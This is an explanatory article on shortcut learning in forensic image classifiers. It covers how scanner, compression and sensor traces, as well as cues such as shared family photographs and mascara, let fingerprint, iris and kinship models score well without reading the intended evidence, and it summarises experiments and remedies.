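# Shortcut learning in forensic AI: when models read how an image was captured instead of the evidence in it

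## What is shortcut learning, and what is an acquisition artefact?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answers in its data, instead of the evidence its developers intended it to use. The model gives right answers until that cue, the shortcut, no longer accompanies the evidence. In models that classify images of fingerprints, irises, faces or diseased tissue, the shortcut is often an acquisition artefact, meaning any trace that capture, digitising, compression or cropping leaves in an image. Sound recordings also contain such traces.

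### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "live face" and "printed photograph". To train one, a developer collects examples, labels each with the right answer, and runs a procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers come close to the labels. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for two classes, in which the trained classifier gives each new input a score, with a higher score meaning "more probably positive". The developer sets a threshold above which an input counts as positive. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

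The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common way to grade a model's scores without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the model tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

A model can memorise its training examples, so a good score on them proves little. Developers therefore shuffle the collection, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. Shuffling makes the two parts alike, so a good test score only supports predictions about more data of the same kind. Any accidental pattern found throughout the collection will appear in both parts, and a model that relies on it can still score well on the test.

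Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate shortcut learning with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when position no longer predicted the answer, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no test with the same layout can show which one a network has learned. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that people wanted the network to use shape.

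### An old problem with a new name

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) introduced "shortcut learning" as a general term. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Many people also use "shortcut" for the cue that the rule relies on, and that sense is more useful when the question is what an image contains.

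Geirhos and his co-authors acknowledged that researchers had already encountered the problem as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect". Hans was a horse that people believed could do arithmetic. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) recounts that he was responding to cues his trainer unknowingly gave through body language.

A less famous animal story in the 2020 paper is closer to the forensic case. In the story, which comes from one researcher's private recollection, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The smell was a by-product of making the coloured walls, much as scanner noise is a by-product of making an image.

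*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from correlations that data collection creates. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so a model that sorts birds by their background exploits a fact about nature. If only the waterbird pictures bear a photographer's signature, the signature predicts the label just as well, but the link exists only in that dataset. Acquisition artefacts are mostly of this second kind. A person's ridge pattern has no natural link to a make of scanner, so when a dataset contains one, it comes from how the collection was planned, usually without the planner noticing.

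### One fingerprint from skin to file

The traces start before there is any image. Touching a surface deforms a finger's skin by an amount that varies with pressure and may differ each time, and sweat can hide ridge detail. Orandi, Watson and colleagues (2024) list both effects, based on what they call anecdotal evidence, in *Contactless Fingerprint Capture and Data Interchange Best Practice Recommendation*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

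The next step is to record the print. In the traditional method, described in a manual from the US Office of Justice Programs, an operator puts a thin coat of black ink on the finger and rolls it on a card. With a live scanner, the operator rolls the finger the same way on the scanner's plate, without ink. NIST warns that newer contactless devices may capture the fingernail or the background as well as the print.

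Operators also affect image quality. Higgins (1995), in *Standards for the Electronic Submission of Fingerprint Cards to the FBI*, reported that the bureau was rejecting about 2% of inked criminal cards and about 10% of inked civil cards as illegible, and he blamed poor training and weak quality control where the prints were taken. These figures are three decades old, but they show how a cue can arise. A dataset that drew one class from criminal files and the other from civil files would have had a built-in difference in print quality.

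An inked card then goes through a scanner. For one public collection, NIST digitised 888 arrest cards, some pristine and some faded or badly damaged, at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pixels per inch. Software cuts the individual prints out of the card and compresses them. Watson's *Plain and Rolled Images from Paired Fingerprint Cards* describes another collection, in which 216 pairs of cards were scanned at 500 pixels per inch, cropped into single prints, and compressed at 15:1 with WSQ, a method designed for fingerprints that discards some detail.

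For images at 1,000 pixels per inch, *Compression Guidance for 1000 ppi Friction Ridge Imagery* (Orandi, Libert and colleagues, 2014) recommends a different format, the general-purpose JPEG 2000, at 10:1 for prints taken under controlled conditions, and lossless compression for marks found at crime scenes. Under this guidance, compression history alone could separate crime-scene marks from reference prints. If an older system needs 500 pixels per inch, software blurs the larger image slightly and drops every other row and column. Fingerprint examiners could see differences in quality between different methods of shrinking an image.

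NIST had examiners compare compressed fingerprints with uncompressed ones. At a compression ratio of 10:1, they saw some degradation, nearly all of it harmless, in 98 of 200 pairs of rolled ink prints and 77 of 200 pairs of rolled live-scan prints. The same compression setting therefore caused visible degradation more often in ink prints than in live scans.

A second experiment used a matching program, which gives two prints a higher score the more alike they are. The researchers matched each of 2,448 scanned prints against itself. The median score was 499 when both copies were compressed at 10:1, but 224 when one was compressed at 10:1 and the other at 15:1. Prints from different people scored 7. The gap would be smaller for two separate impressions of one finger, because the 499 came from comparing each image with an exact duplicate. The experiment shows that compression alone changes what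 software extracts from a print, but not that any classifier has learned to use the change.

These traces fall into three kinds:

- **Capture device:** the difference between ink and a live sensor, the noise and sharpness of a particular scanner, the resolution at which it works.
- **Processing:** whatever shrinking, compression and cropping do to the image afterwards.
- **Presentation:** how someone prepared the subject or showed it to the sensor, which for a finger means pressure, sweat and background. In other fields it might be make-up on a face or a surgical instrument in a medical picture.

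Device and processing traces are acquisition artefacts, and traces of presentation are presentation artefacts. The borders between device, processing and presentation traces are not sharp. For instance, a scanner sets an image's resolution, but software may change it later.

The last stage is storage, which determines whether anyone can trace these artefacts afterwards. The 2024 recommendation provides fields for a device's make, model, serial number and software version, but makes them mandatory only for contactless captures. NIST says the current American exchange standard, ANSI/NIST-ITL 1-2025, now also supports contactless capture. If a collection has no device records, nobody can measure any link between scanner and label, however strong it is.

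### Two scanners

An invented example shows how such a link can affect a test score. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 prints, 500 of class A and 500 of class B. Scanner 1 produced 400 of the A prints and 100 of the B prints. Scanner 2 produced the other 100 A prints and 400 B prints.

The device–label correlation, written φ (phi), measures how strongly the scanner goes with the class. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no link. To get it, multiply the two counts that follow the pattern (A on scanner 1, B on scanner 2), subtract the product of the two counts that break it, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals (each class, each scanner):

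φ = (400 × 400 − 100 × 100) / √(500 × 500 × 500 × 500) = 150,000 / 250,000 = 0.6

A rule that ignores the ridges and answers "A" for every print from scanner 1 and "B" for every print from scanner 2 is right for 800 of the 1,000 prints. Shuffling the prints and setting aside 200 at random for testing does not expose the problem, because about 160 of them will follow the same pattern and the rule will again score about 80%. A rule that does read the ridges, and gets 75% of prints right whichever scanner made them, would probably score lower on this test.

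| Test set | φ | Scanner rule, accuracy | Scanner rule, AUC | Ridge rule, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.6 | 80% | 0.80 | 75% |
| Scanners balanced across classes | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 75% |
| Link reversed | −0.6 | 20% | 0.20 | 75% |

The worthless scanner rule gets the best score on the ordinary test, so a developer who picks the model with the best score will pick it. A training procedure that rewards right answers also favours it. The average score doesn't show where the errors fall. The scanner rule is wrong on all 200 prints that break the pattern. This fits the warning in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) that performance can drop sharply when such a pattern changes or disappears, especially for minority groups in the data.

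The scanner here is a confounder, meaning a variable linked to both the image and the label, so its effect can be mistaken for a real relation between them. In causal analysis, the word has a stricter meaning, which is a common cause of two correlated variables. In that sense, the confounder would be whatever sent most A prints to scanner 1, perhaps two offices with different caseloads and equipment. Steinmann and colleagues would like machine-learning researchers to use the strict sense, because many use "confounder" as a synonym for "shortcut".

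Real networks rarely rely on the shortcut alone, as the scanner rule does. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) ran a nearly identical experiment on retinal scans, where the task was to spot drusen, small deposits that can signal disease. They applied a filter that imitates acquisition noise and arranged the training set so that filter and diagnosis agreed in 95% of images, which makes φ about 0.9. An ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.99 on test scans without the filter, 0.92 on a balanced set and 0.74 on a set with the link reversed, though the last figure varied considerably between training runs. A network that had learned only the filter would have scored about 0.05 on the reversed set, so this one had learned something about drusen but also relied on the filter.

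Their chest X-ray experiment had a different confounder, the patient's sex, and the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. The AUC was 0.79 on the standard test set, 0.79 on the balanced one and 0.46 on the reversed one. The model's dependence on sex showed only on the reversed set, where the link between sex and disease ran the other way. Comparing the standard and balanced sets could reveal little, because neither tied disease to sex as tightly as the training set did.

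### Overfitting, unfairness and unfamiliar devices

Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, though people often confuse the two. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples that new examples from the same source do not share, so it does badly when tested on the held-back part of the collection. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on that test, because the cue is present in the held-back part too. More data of the same kind tends to fix overfitting but not shortcut learning, because another 10,000 prints from the same two scanners, in the same proportions, would leave φ at 0.6.

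Unfairness between groups overlaps with shortcut learning but is a separate problem. Sahidullah and colleagues distinguish bias that comes from accidental links in the data, which undermines a model's technical reliability, from bias in how well a system serves people of different race, gender or age. A fingerprint model that makes more mistakes on worn skin because its training set contained few manual workers treats people unequally, even though it may use only the ridges. Geirhos and colleagues count some unfairness, but not all, as shortcut learning. They cite a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

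In a laboratory, the most important distinction is between a shortcut and an ordinary loss of accuracy on a new device. Orandi and colleagues caution that contactless images differ fundamentally from contact prints and can reduce the accuracy of existing systems. Even NIST's own software for grading print quality can give unreliable results on them. These problems can occur without any link between device and label. A model may have learned to read ridges and still fail on images unlike any in its training data, so a drop in accuracy on a new scanner does not by itself prove a shortcut. The two-scanner example avoids this ambiguity because both scanners appear in training and the balanced set contains no unfamiliar images. The reversed set is even stronger evidence, because unfamiliar images should push a model towards guessing, which would give an AUC near 0.5 rather than 0.20.

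## How does a network come to read the camera instead of the subject?

A scanner or camera can serve as a shortcut only if it leaves traces in the pixels that a network can detect. Most of these traces are too faint for people to see. Investigators have studied them for about twenty years, mostly to work out which camera took a picture or whether someone has altered it.

### Traces of the lens and sensor

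A lens cannot focus all colours at exactly the same point, so the red, green and blue parts of a picture are slightly misaligned. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) describes how investigators use this misalignment and most of the traces that arise later in the camera.

A camera sensor measures only brightness, so manufacturers cover it with a grid of tiny filters to capture colour. In the common Bayer pattern, half the pixels record green, a quarter red and a quarter blue (*Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling*, 2025). Software then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the surrounding pixels, which is called demosaicing. Because the filter grid repeats, the way these estimates depend on their neighbours also repeats across the whole picture. This regularity differs between camera models because their grids and formulas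 differ. A scanner with a monochrome sensor skips demosaicing, so its images lack this regularity.

Photo response non-uniformity (PRNU) can identify an individual device. Manufacturing flaws make each pixel slightly too sensitive or not sensitive enough. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive records a true brightness of 100 as 101, and 200 as 202. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) describes these errors as unique to each sensor and constant over time.

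To extract the pattern, an investigator smooths a picture with a denoising program and subtracts the result from the original. Most of the scene cancels out, leaving a noise residual. One residual contains a lot of random noise as well as the PRNU, so the investigator combines residuals from many pictures taken by the same camera. At each pixel, the estimate is

K = (R₁D₁ + R₂D₂ + …) / (D₁² + D₂² + …)

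where R is the residual and D the smoothed brightness in each picture. Random noise tends to cancel out, and bright pictures, in which the PRNU is strongest, count for more. The investigator then checks how well the residual of a questioned picture correlates with this pattern. According to Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu (2025), in *PRNU-Bench*, the usual comparison typically needs more than 50 reference pictures for the best accuracy.

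Modern phones process pictures so heavily that pictures from different phones of the same model share other patterns as well. Loison and colleagues tested 30 recent phones, comparing each only with others of the same model and software version. For the iPhone 17 Pro Max running iOS 26.1, at a threshold that wrongly accepted 5% of mismatches, the standard score matched only 11.2% of pictures to the right phone. When the researchers subtracted the average score that each picture got with the other phones in its group, the figure rose to 93.8%, so the shared patterns had masked each phone's individual pattern without erasing it. That group had only four phones, and the method assumes that the true source is among the candidates. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) reports a similar problem on several Samsung phones, where shared diagonal patterns cause false matches.

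Patterns shared by phones of the same model make it harder to identify one phone, but *A comparison study of CNN denoisers on PRNU extraction* (2021) points out that they identify the camera model. They are probably also a bigger danger to a classifier than the PRNU of a single unit, which is weak and tied to exact pixel positions. If two offices own different makes of scanner, every unit of each make repeats a cue that the network can learn.

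### Traces of compression and resizing

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, adds traces in several steps. It first separates a picture into one channel for brightness and two for colour. Then, in a step called chroma subsampling, it often halves the resolution of the colour channels in both directions, because people notice lost colour detail less than lost brightness detail. Next, it cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to finely detailed.

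Quantisation, the step that discards detail, divides the amount of each wave by a number from a table and rounds the result. Suppose a block contains 37 units of some wave. If the table entry is 10, the result is 3.7, which rounds to 4 and decodes to 40. If the entry is 16, the result rounds to 2 and decodes to 32. Across a whole picture, the restored amounts therefore cluster at multiples of the table's entries, and traces of this can survive conversion to another format. Faint edges also appear along an 8-pixel grid because JPEG handles each block separately. Verdoliva notes that camera makers use their own tables and rounding rules, so compression can also point to a camera model.

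Many networks take inputs only 224 pixels wide, so developers shrink pictures before training. Shrinking computes each new pixel from several old ones, which smooths away fine detail. Croitoru and colleagues found that they could still identify cameras from shrunken pictures, but much less accurately. Shrinking should weaken the PRNU of a single sensor more than it weakens broader differences in sharpness, colour processing and compression.

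The fingerprint formats WSQ and JPEG 2000 describe an image with wavelets, which capture detail at several scales, instead of cutting it into 8-pixel blocks. At strong compression, JPEG 2000 blurs ridges. Mari, Cavasin and colleagues warn in *Effectiveness of learning-based image codecs on fingerprint storage* (2024) that such distortion can erase minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, and cut ridges or add new ones.

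Learned codecs are a newer kind of compression. One neural network reduces the image to a compact set of numbers, which the program rounds and stores, and another rebuilds the image from them, filling in detail according to what was common in its training images. Mari and colleagues trained a codec on 12,000 fingerprints and found that it needed 47.8% less data than JPEG 2000 for the same measured quality. It preserved minutiae better at equal file size, but JPEG 2000 did better at equal structural similarity. The area around the finger always showed the same sensor in their collection, so the codec learned what the sensor looked like and could rebuild that part of the image perfectly.

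A learned codec can also produce an image that looks sharp but has lost real detail. In *Trustworthy Compression?*, Bergmann, Moussa and Riess (2024) tested several codecs on images from groups of ten people. Strong compression made iris-recognition software miss more true matches, while fingerprint recognition was barely affected, probably because ridges are coarser than iris texture. The damage depended on the codec and on the measure of error it was trained to reduce. If the images of two classes pass through different learned codecs, visual inspection may not reveal the difference.

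### When the subject contaminates the camera trace

Investigators can also make the reverse error and mistake image content for sensor noise. Söllinger, Debiasi and Uhl (2020), in *Can you really trust the sensor's PRNU?*, examined eight public collections of finger-vein images, which show the blood vessels under the skin. Many of the images contain the same structures in the same place, such as the edge of the device that holds the finger. Denoising does not separate these structures cleanly from the noise, so some of each structure remains in the residual.

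Söllinger and colleagues put this in a formula. Dividing the residual W by the image I gives

W/I = K + Ψ/I + Ξ/I

where K is the true PRNU, Ψ is leftover image content and Ξ is other noise. Averaging many pictures reduces Ξ because it varies at random. If Ψ is nearly the same every time, averaging preserves it along with K, and the estimate mixes the two.

The researchers tested for contamination by denoising the images again before comparing them with the estimated pattern. Denoising should destroy most of the true sensor signal, so the correlation should fall sharply. In some collections it fell much less for whole images than for the finger region alone, which suggests leftover image content. Contamination would not lower the reported accuracy. Each collection usually came from a single sensor, so a program that recognises a collection's finger holder also identifies the sensor correctly.

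In *Using CNNs to Identify the Origin of Finger Vein Sample Images*, Maser and Uhl (2021) trained networks to identify which of eight collections an image came from, each made with a different sensor. Their smallest network had about 315,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and reached an AUC of 1.0 on whole images and 0.9997 on images cropped to the finger. The networks used differences between the collections, but sensor noise, lighting and the participants' fingers could all have contributed.

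*PRNU-Bench* is designed so that a program gains nothing by relying on the scene. Croitoru and colleagues photographed the same office with 126 sensors, using one side of the room for reference pictures and the opposite side for test pictures. For a forensic classifier, sensor noise and a visible finger holder are equally bad reasons for an answer, but they need different fixes because cropping removes the holder and leaves the noise.

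### Why training favours these traces

Training adjusts a network to reduce its error, called the loss. If scanner noise goes with the label, detecting it lowers the loss.

Capture traces also tend to be simple. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that networks tend to rely on simple features even when a more complex feature is more informative. An image network slides small grids of weights across the picture. A 3-by-3 grid with 1 in the centre and −1/8 in the other eight positions subtracts from each pixel the average of its neighbours, much as an investigator's denoising step does, and this single grid is enough to expose noise and sharpness. To compare ridge patterns, a network has to combine edges into ridges and ridges into an arrangement, while allowing for the finger's position and the stretch of the skin.

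The traces are also present in every image and nearly everywhere within it. A particular ridge ending occupies a few pixels and may fall outside the frame, but compression affects every block. The cue is therefore available at every step of training, and a network can use it to lower the loss early. Once the loss is low, less error remains to drive the network to learn anything harder. This order of events is plausible, but Stojnić and colleagues did not measure it, because their experiments compared finished networks.

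### Camera traces in general-purpose encoders

Developers often start from an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that other programs can use. Many encoders are foundation models, large networks trained on broad data whose features serve many tasks. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders without retraining them. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the features to see whether the features encode information about how each picture was made.

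To test the effects of processing, the researchers altered pictures themselves, using six JPEG settings, three degrees of sharpening, three sizes and four ways of computing resized pixels. Models trained to match pictures with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, were the most sensitive to these changes. Probes on these models could identify the JPEG setting, sharpening and size with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, generally encoded the least information about processing.

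Facts about capture were harder to test because people use different cameras for different subjects. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs with camera records from the website Flickr, and made sure that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets. They blacked out the central 95% of each picture, which was enough to stop the encoders recognising objects. With only a thin border visible, accuracy was modest but above the 11% expected from guessing. Probes on every caption-trained model correctly identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and on some models more than 30%.

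A feature can contain a trace that doesn't affect any decision, so the researchers also tested whether these traces did. They had a program recognise the object in a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. In one arrangement, only training pictures of the same object shared the test picture's JPEG setting. In the other, only pictures of different objects shared it. The sensitive encoders' accuracy differed considerably between the two arrangements.

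Accuracy was only slightly below normal when every training picture had a different compression setting from the test picture, or when the settings were random. The damage therefore came mainly from a link between compression and the object, rather than from unfamiliar compression itself. This fits the distinction between a shortcut and an ordinary loss of accuracy on a new device.

A second test used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same object or scene, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among other photographs. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

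### Where the sensitivity comes from

Ramos and colleagues could not establish why encoders retain these traces. *Invisible Shortcuts*, by a team that included some of the same researchers, proposes that the cause is shortcut learning. Under this explanation, pictures of some subjects tend to share cameras and processing, so a network learns the traces because they help predict the subject.

The team measured two things. Metadata prediction is how accurately a probe names a picture's JPEG setting, camera make or similar property. Semantic distraction is how much such properties disturb recognition of the subject. For processing, it is the gap in accuracy between the arrangement that helps and the one that misleads, so if an encoder scored 80% in the first and 74% in the second, its distraction would be 6 percentage points. For cameras, it is the corresponding gap in the paired-photograph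 test.

To measure links in the training data, the researchers used Cramér's V, which extends the idea of φ to variables with many categories. It runs from 0, for no link, to 1:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of images and k is the number of categories in whichever variable has fewer. χ² is the sum, over every combination of categories, of the squared difference between the actual count and the count expected without a link, divided by the expected count. In the two-scanner example from the previous section, the expected count is 250 prints for each of the four combinations, and the actual counts are 400 or 100. Each combination contributes 150²/250 = 90, so χ² is 360 and V is √(360/1,000) = 0.6, the same as φ.

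V between JPEG settings and object labels was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Networks trained on the larger collection encoded more metadata and showed more distraction. Both values are small, and Stojnić and colleagues rely only on the comparison between them. That comparison still needs some caution, because V is rarely exactly 0 in real data. Chance alone would give an uncorrected V of about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million pictures, and about 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. The two collections also differ in size and variety, and the training methods were not identical.

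The controlled experiment is much stronger evidence. The researchers defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels with two kinds of chroma subsampling, and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet-1k class. They then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. At a probability of 0% there was no link between setting and class, at 10% V was about 0.1, and at 80% it was about 0.8. They trained a ResNet50, a widely used image network, on each version of the training set.

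Even when the link between JPEG setting and class was at 100%, the setting was only a hint, because around 45 classes shared each one. A network that read the setting perfectly and nothing else would have been right about 2% of the time. The networks used the hint anyway, and as the link grew stronger, probes could read the setting more accurately and distraction increased. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed while the link was weak, then dropped noticeably. On test pictures with the same artificial link, accuracy rose, so an ordinary split into training and test parts would have hidden the drop.

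Networks that became sensitive to one trace also became sensitive to others. When the researchers linked JPEG settings to classes during training, resizing, camera make and lens aperture also became easier to predict from the networks, although none of these was linked to the classes. The networks seem to have learned to preserve fine pixel detail in general. The main pattern also held for two other networks, and when the researchers linked classes to image size instead of compression. Linking every picture in some classes to a setting seemed to have more effect than linking some pictures in every class.

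Measurements inside the networks suggest how this happens. A ResNet50 processes a picture in five successive blocks. In every version, the metadata was easy to predict after just two blocks. With ordinary training, this information weakened in the deeper blocks, where the network builds its representation of objects, but with a strong JPEG link in the data it kept getting stronger. Early layers may therefore pick up capture traces with or without the link, and the link affects whether later layers discard them.

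Camera settings are harder to manipulate after the fact than compression, so the researchers turned to LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. About 40 million pictures in the version they used still had camera records, and software sorted their captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures, for instance, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers picked three subsets of 6.4 million pictures in which V, the strength of the link between topic and camera settings, was 0.396, 0.255 (the natural level) or 0.166. Networks trained on the most strongly linked subset showed the most distraction and the weakest object recognition. The least linked subset gave the best recognition and usually the least distraction. Metadata prediction showed no clear trend. Changing the link meant choosing different pictures, so this experiment is less controlled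 than the JPEG one, but it extends the finding to real differences in capture.

### Reducing the sensitivity

Ramos and colleagues suspected that self-supervised encoders were less sensitive to processing and camera traces because of augmentation, which randomly alters training pictures so that a network cannot depend on the details that change. They trained a caption-based model with random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. This made processing traces much harder to predict and camera traces somewhat harder. Augmentation isn't the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another caption-based model, encodes relatively little about JPEG even though it was trained without augmentation.

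Stojnić and colleagues found the same on ResNet50. Blurring alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. Combining blurring with colour changes and grey conversion reduced both.

The researchers also developed a repair for encoders that have already been trained. It adds a single layer that transforms the features, and a probe that predicts the JPEG setting from the result. Training alternates between improving the probe and adjusting the layer to move the probe's predictions closer to equal probabilities for every setting. This is adversarial training, because the two parts have opposing objectives. The layer's training also keeps the features close to the originals and moves apart the features of pictures that share a setting. The researchers used only JPEG labels, but sensitivity to other traces fell as well.

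The table gives their results for ResNet50 on ImageNet-1k. Guessing would give about 17% for JPEG setting and 11% for camera make.

| Remedy | JPEG setting, accuracy | Camera make, accuracy | Object, accuracy | JPEG distraction, points | Camera distraction, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
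| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Together the remedies removed most of the JPEG distraction and more than half of the camera distraction, but they lowered object recognition by 1.7 points. Probes still did better than chance, so traces remained in the features. The adversarial layer also improved many encoders' accuracy on unusual pictures such as sketches, though it sometimes hurt encoders that were less sensitive to begin with, such as the self-supervised DINOv2.

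This sensitivity is useful for some tasks. Other researchers had found CLIP's features surprisingly good at distinguishing generated pictures from photographs, and Stojnić and colleagues tested whether this comes from attention to fine pixel detail. The ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy at detecting generated or manipulated pictures across 19 test sets, not far above guessing. Networks trained with strong JPEG links did noticeably better. Sensitivity to capture traces thus partly explains CLIP's success, but it is also a risk if the real and generated pictures in a dataset have different compression histories.

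### What this implies for a forensic model

Neither team tested forensic classifiers, so the consequences for them have to be inferred. Suppose a laboratory trains a small classifier to sort fingerprints using features from an unchanged general encoder. If those features already separate two scanners, the classifier can use that difference immediately, and a few hundred prints might be enough for it to learn to do so. Whether it does depends largely on the laboratory's own data. At a φ of 0.6, as in the two-scanner example, the scanner predicts the class far better than JPEG settings did in ImageNet. The worst case is probably a collection in which one class comes entirely from one scanner.

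An encoder that is less sensitive to traces of how a photograph was captured, such as DINOv2, may be a safer starting point than CLIP, but fingerprints are very unlike photographs and the ranking might change. Some remedies also transfer poorly. Changing colours or converting to grey does little for an image that is already grey, and blurring can remove the fine ridge detail an examiner needs. Training the whole encoder further on forensic images could make it less or more sensitive to the traces, depending on whether they help predict the labels in those images.

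## What have face and iris classifiers been found to read?

Researchers have isolated a shortcut most clearly in kinship verification, which means deciding from two face photographs whether the people are close relatives. They have also found that much of the apparent success in predicting sex from the iris came from the surrounding eyelids, lashes and make-up. Two more famous claims, that software can recognise criminals or gay people from a face photograph, are harder to settle because the photographs differ in many ways at once.

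### Relatives cut from the same photograph

Two widely used kinship collections, KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II, pair pictures of public figures with pictures of their parents or children. Many of the related pairs were cropped from a single family photograph, while unrelated pairs normally combine faces from different photographs. Faces from one photograph share lighting, blur, colour tone, background and camera noise. They also share a date, so the age gap between parent and child is about the age at which people usually have children.

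In 2016 Miguel Bordallo López and two co-authors showed that a program could exploit this by comparing only the average colours of the two images. Its results were comparable to those of real kinship models. They recommended that researchers stop using both collections.

Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *From Same Photo*, tested how well a neural network could tell whether two faces came from the same photograph. They needed group photographs of unrelated people, so they searched the web for terms such as "business meeting" and "school students". This gave them 24,827 photographs containing 914,517 possible pairs of faces. For every pair, they made a counterexample by replacing one face with a face from another photograph. They used an existing face-recognition network, which they left unchanged, to extract features from each face, and trained new layers to classify each pair from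 the two sets of features. The AUC was 0.98 on new photographs.

The researchers then used this classifier to predict kinship, which it had never been trained to do, by treating "same photograph" as "related". They used kinship labels only to set the threshold and, it seems, to choose how tightly to crop the faces, which may have raised the scores slightly. The result is an artefact-only baseline, the score a model can reach from the suspected artefact alone.

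| Kinship benchmark | Same-photograph classifier | People | Median published model | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8% | 71.0% | 78.8% | 96.9% |
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2% | 74.0% | 82.8% | 97.1% |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7% | 67.2% | 79.0% | 94.4% |
| TSKinFace | 88.6% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6% | not given | 68.8% | 74.9% |

The classifier did much better than people and better than most models designed to recognize kinship on KinFaceW-II, but only a little better than guessing on Families in the Wild, a far larger collection.

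The likely reason for that contrast is that far fewer of the related pairs in Families in the Wild share a photograph. The classifier might also have detected family resemblance, since it started from features meant for recognising faces and a few of the group photographs may have included relatives. Or it might have learned that people in a group photograph tend to be similar in age or ancestry. Either ability should have helped on Families in the Wild too. That benchmark is harder, so a weak effect is possible, but it could hardly account for 90.2% on KinFaceW-II.

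The experiment doesn't prove that any particular kinship model used the shortcut, though Dawson and colleagues thought neural networks probably had, since the cue is much easier to detect than kinship. The best model on KinFaceW-II scored 7 points higher than their classifier, but we can't attribute that gap to kinship either. A model trained on the benchmark itself could have learned to use the shared photograph more effectively, or to detect implausible ages in the unrelated pairs.

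Dawson and colleagues advised anyone building a kinship collection to run a same-photograph classifier on it, then either remove the same-photograph cue or make it equally common in related and unrelated pairs. *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (Robinson, Shao and Fu, 2020) used Families in the Wild as the main benchmark in its experiments, with a best accuracy of 78%. Its list of collections still gave scores of 96.9% and 97.1% for the KinFaceW sets, with only a brief label noting that the pairs came from the "same + different photo".

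### Sex from the iris, or from mascara

The iris is the coloured ring around the pupil, and its fine texture differs enough between people to identify them. From 2007 onwards, several teams reported that software could also predict a person's sex from this texture, in one case with 97% accuracy. None of them described what distinguishes a man's iris from a woman's.

Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017), in *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, re-examined whether a person's sex can be predicted from iris images. They reviewed six earlier studies, four of which Bowyer had co-authored, including the one that reported 97% accuracy. In four of the six, at least some experiments trained and tested on pictures of the same people. A network can then recognise a person from training and repeat the label without learning anything about sex. The team's own network averaged 77% on a collection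 that allowed this overlap and 61% on one that did not, though the collections contained different numbers of people, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap. Accuracy in single trials ranged from 40% to 100%, so a result based on one random division of the data could be misleading.

The second problem was make-up. The collection without overlap contained 3,000 near-infrared images, half of which showed women. The researchers found visible mascara or eyeliner in just over 60% of the women's images and in none of the men's. Applying the formula for φ to cosmetics instead of scanners gives about 0.65. Labelling every image with visible cosmetics "woman" and every other image "man" would be right about 80% of the time.

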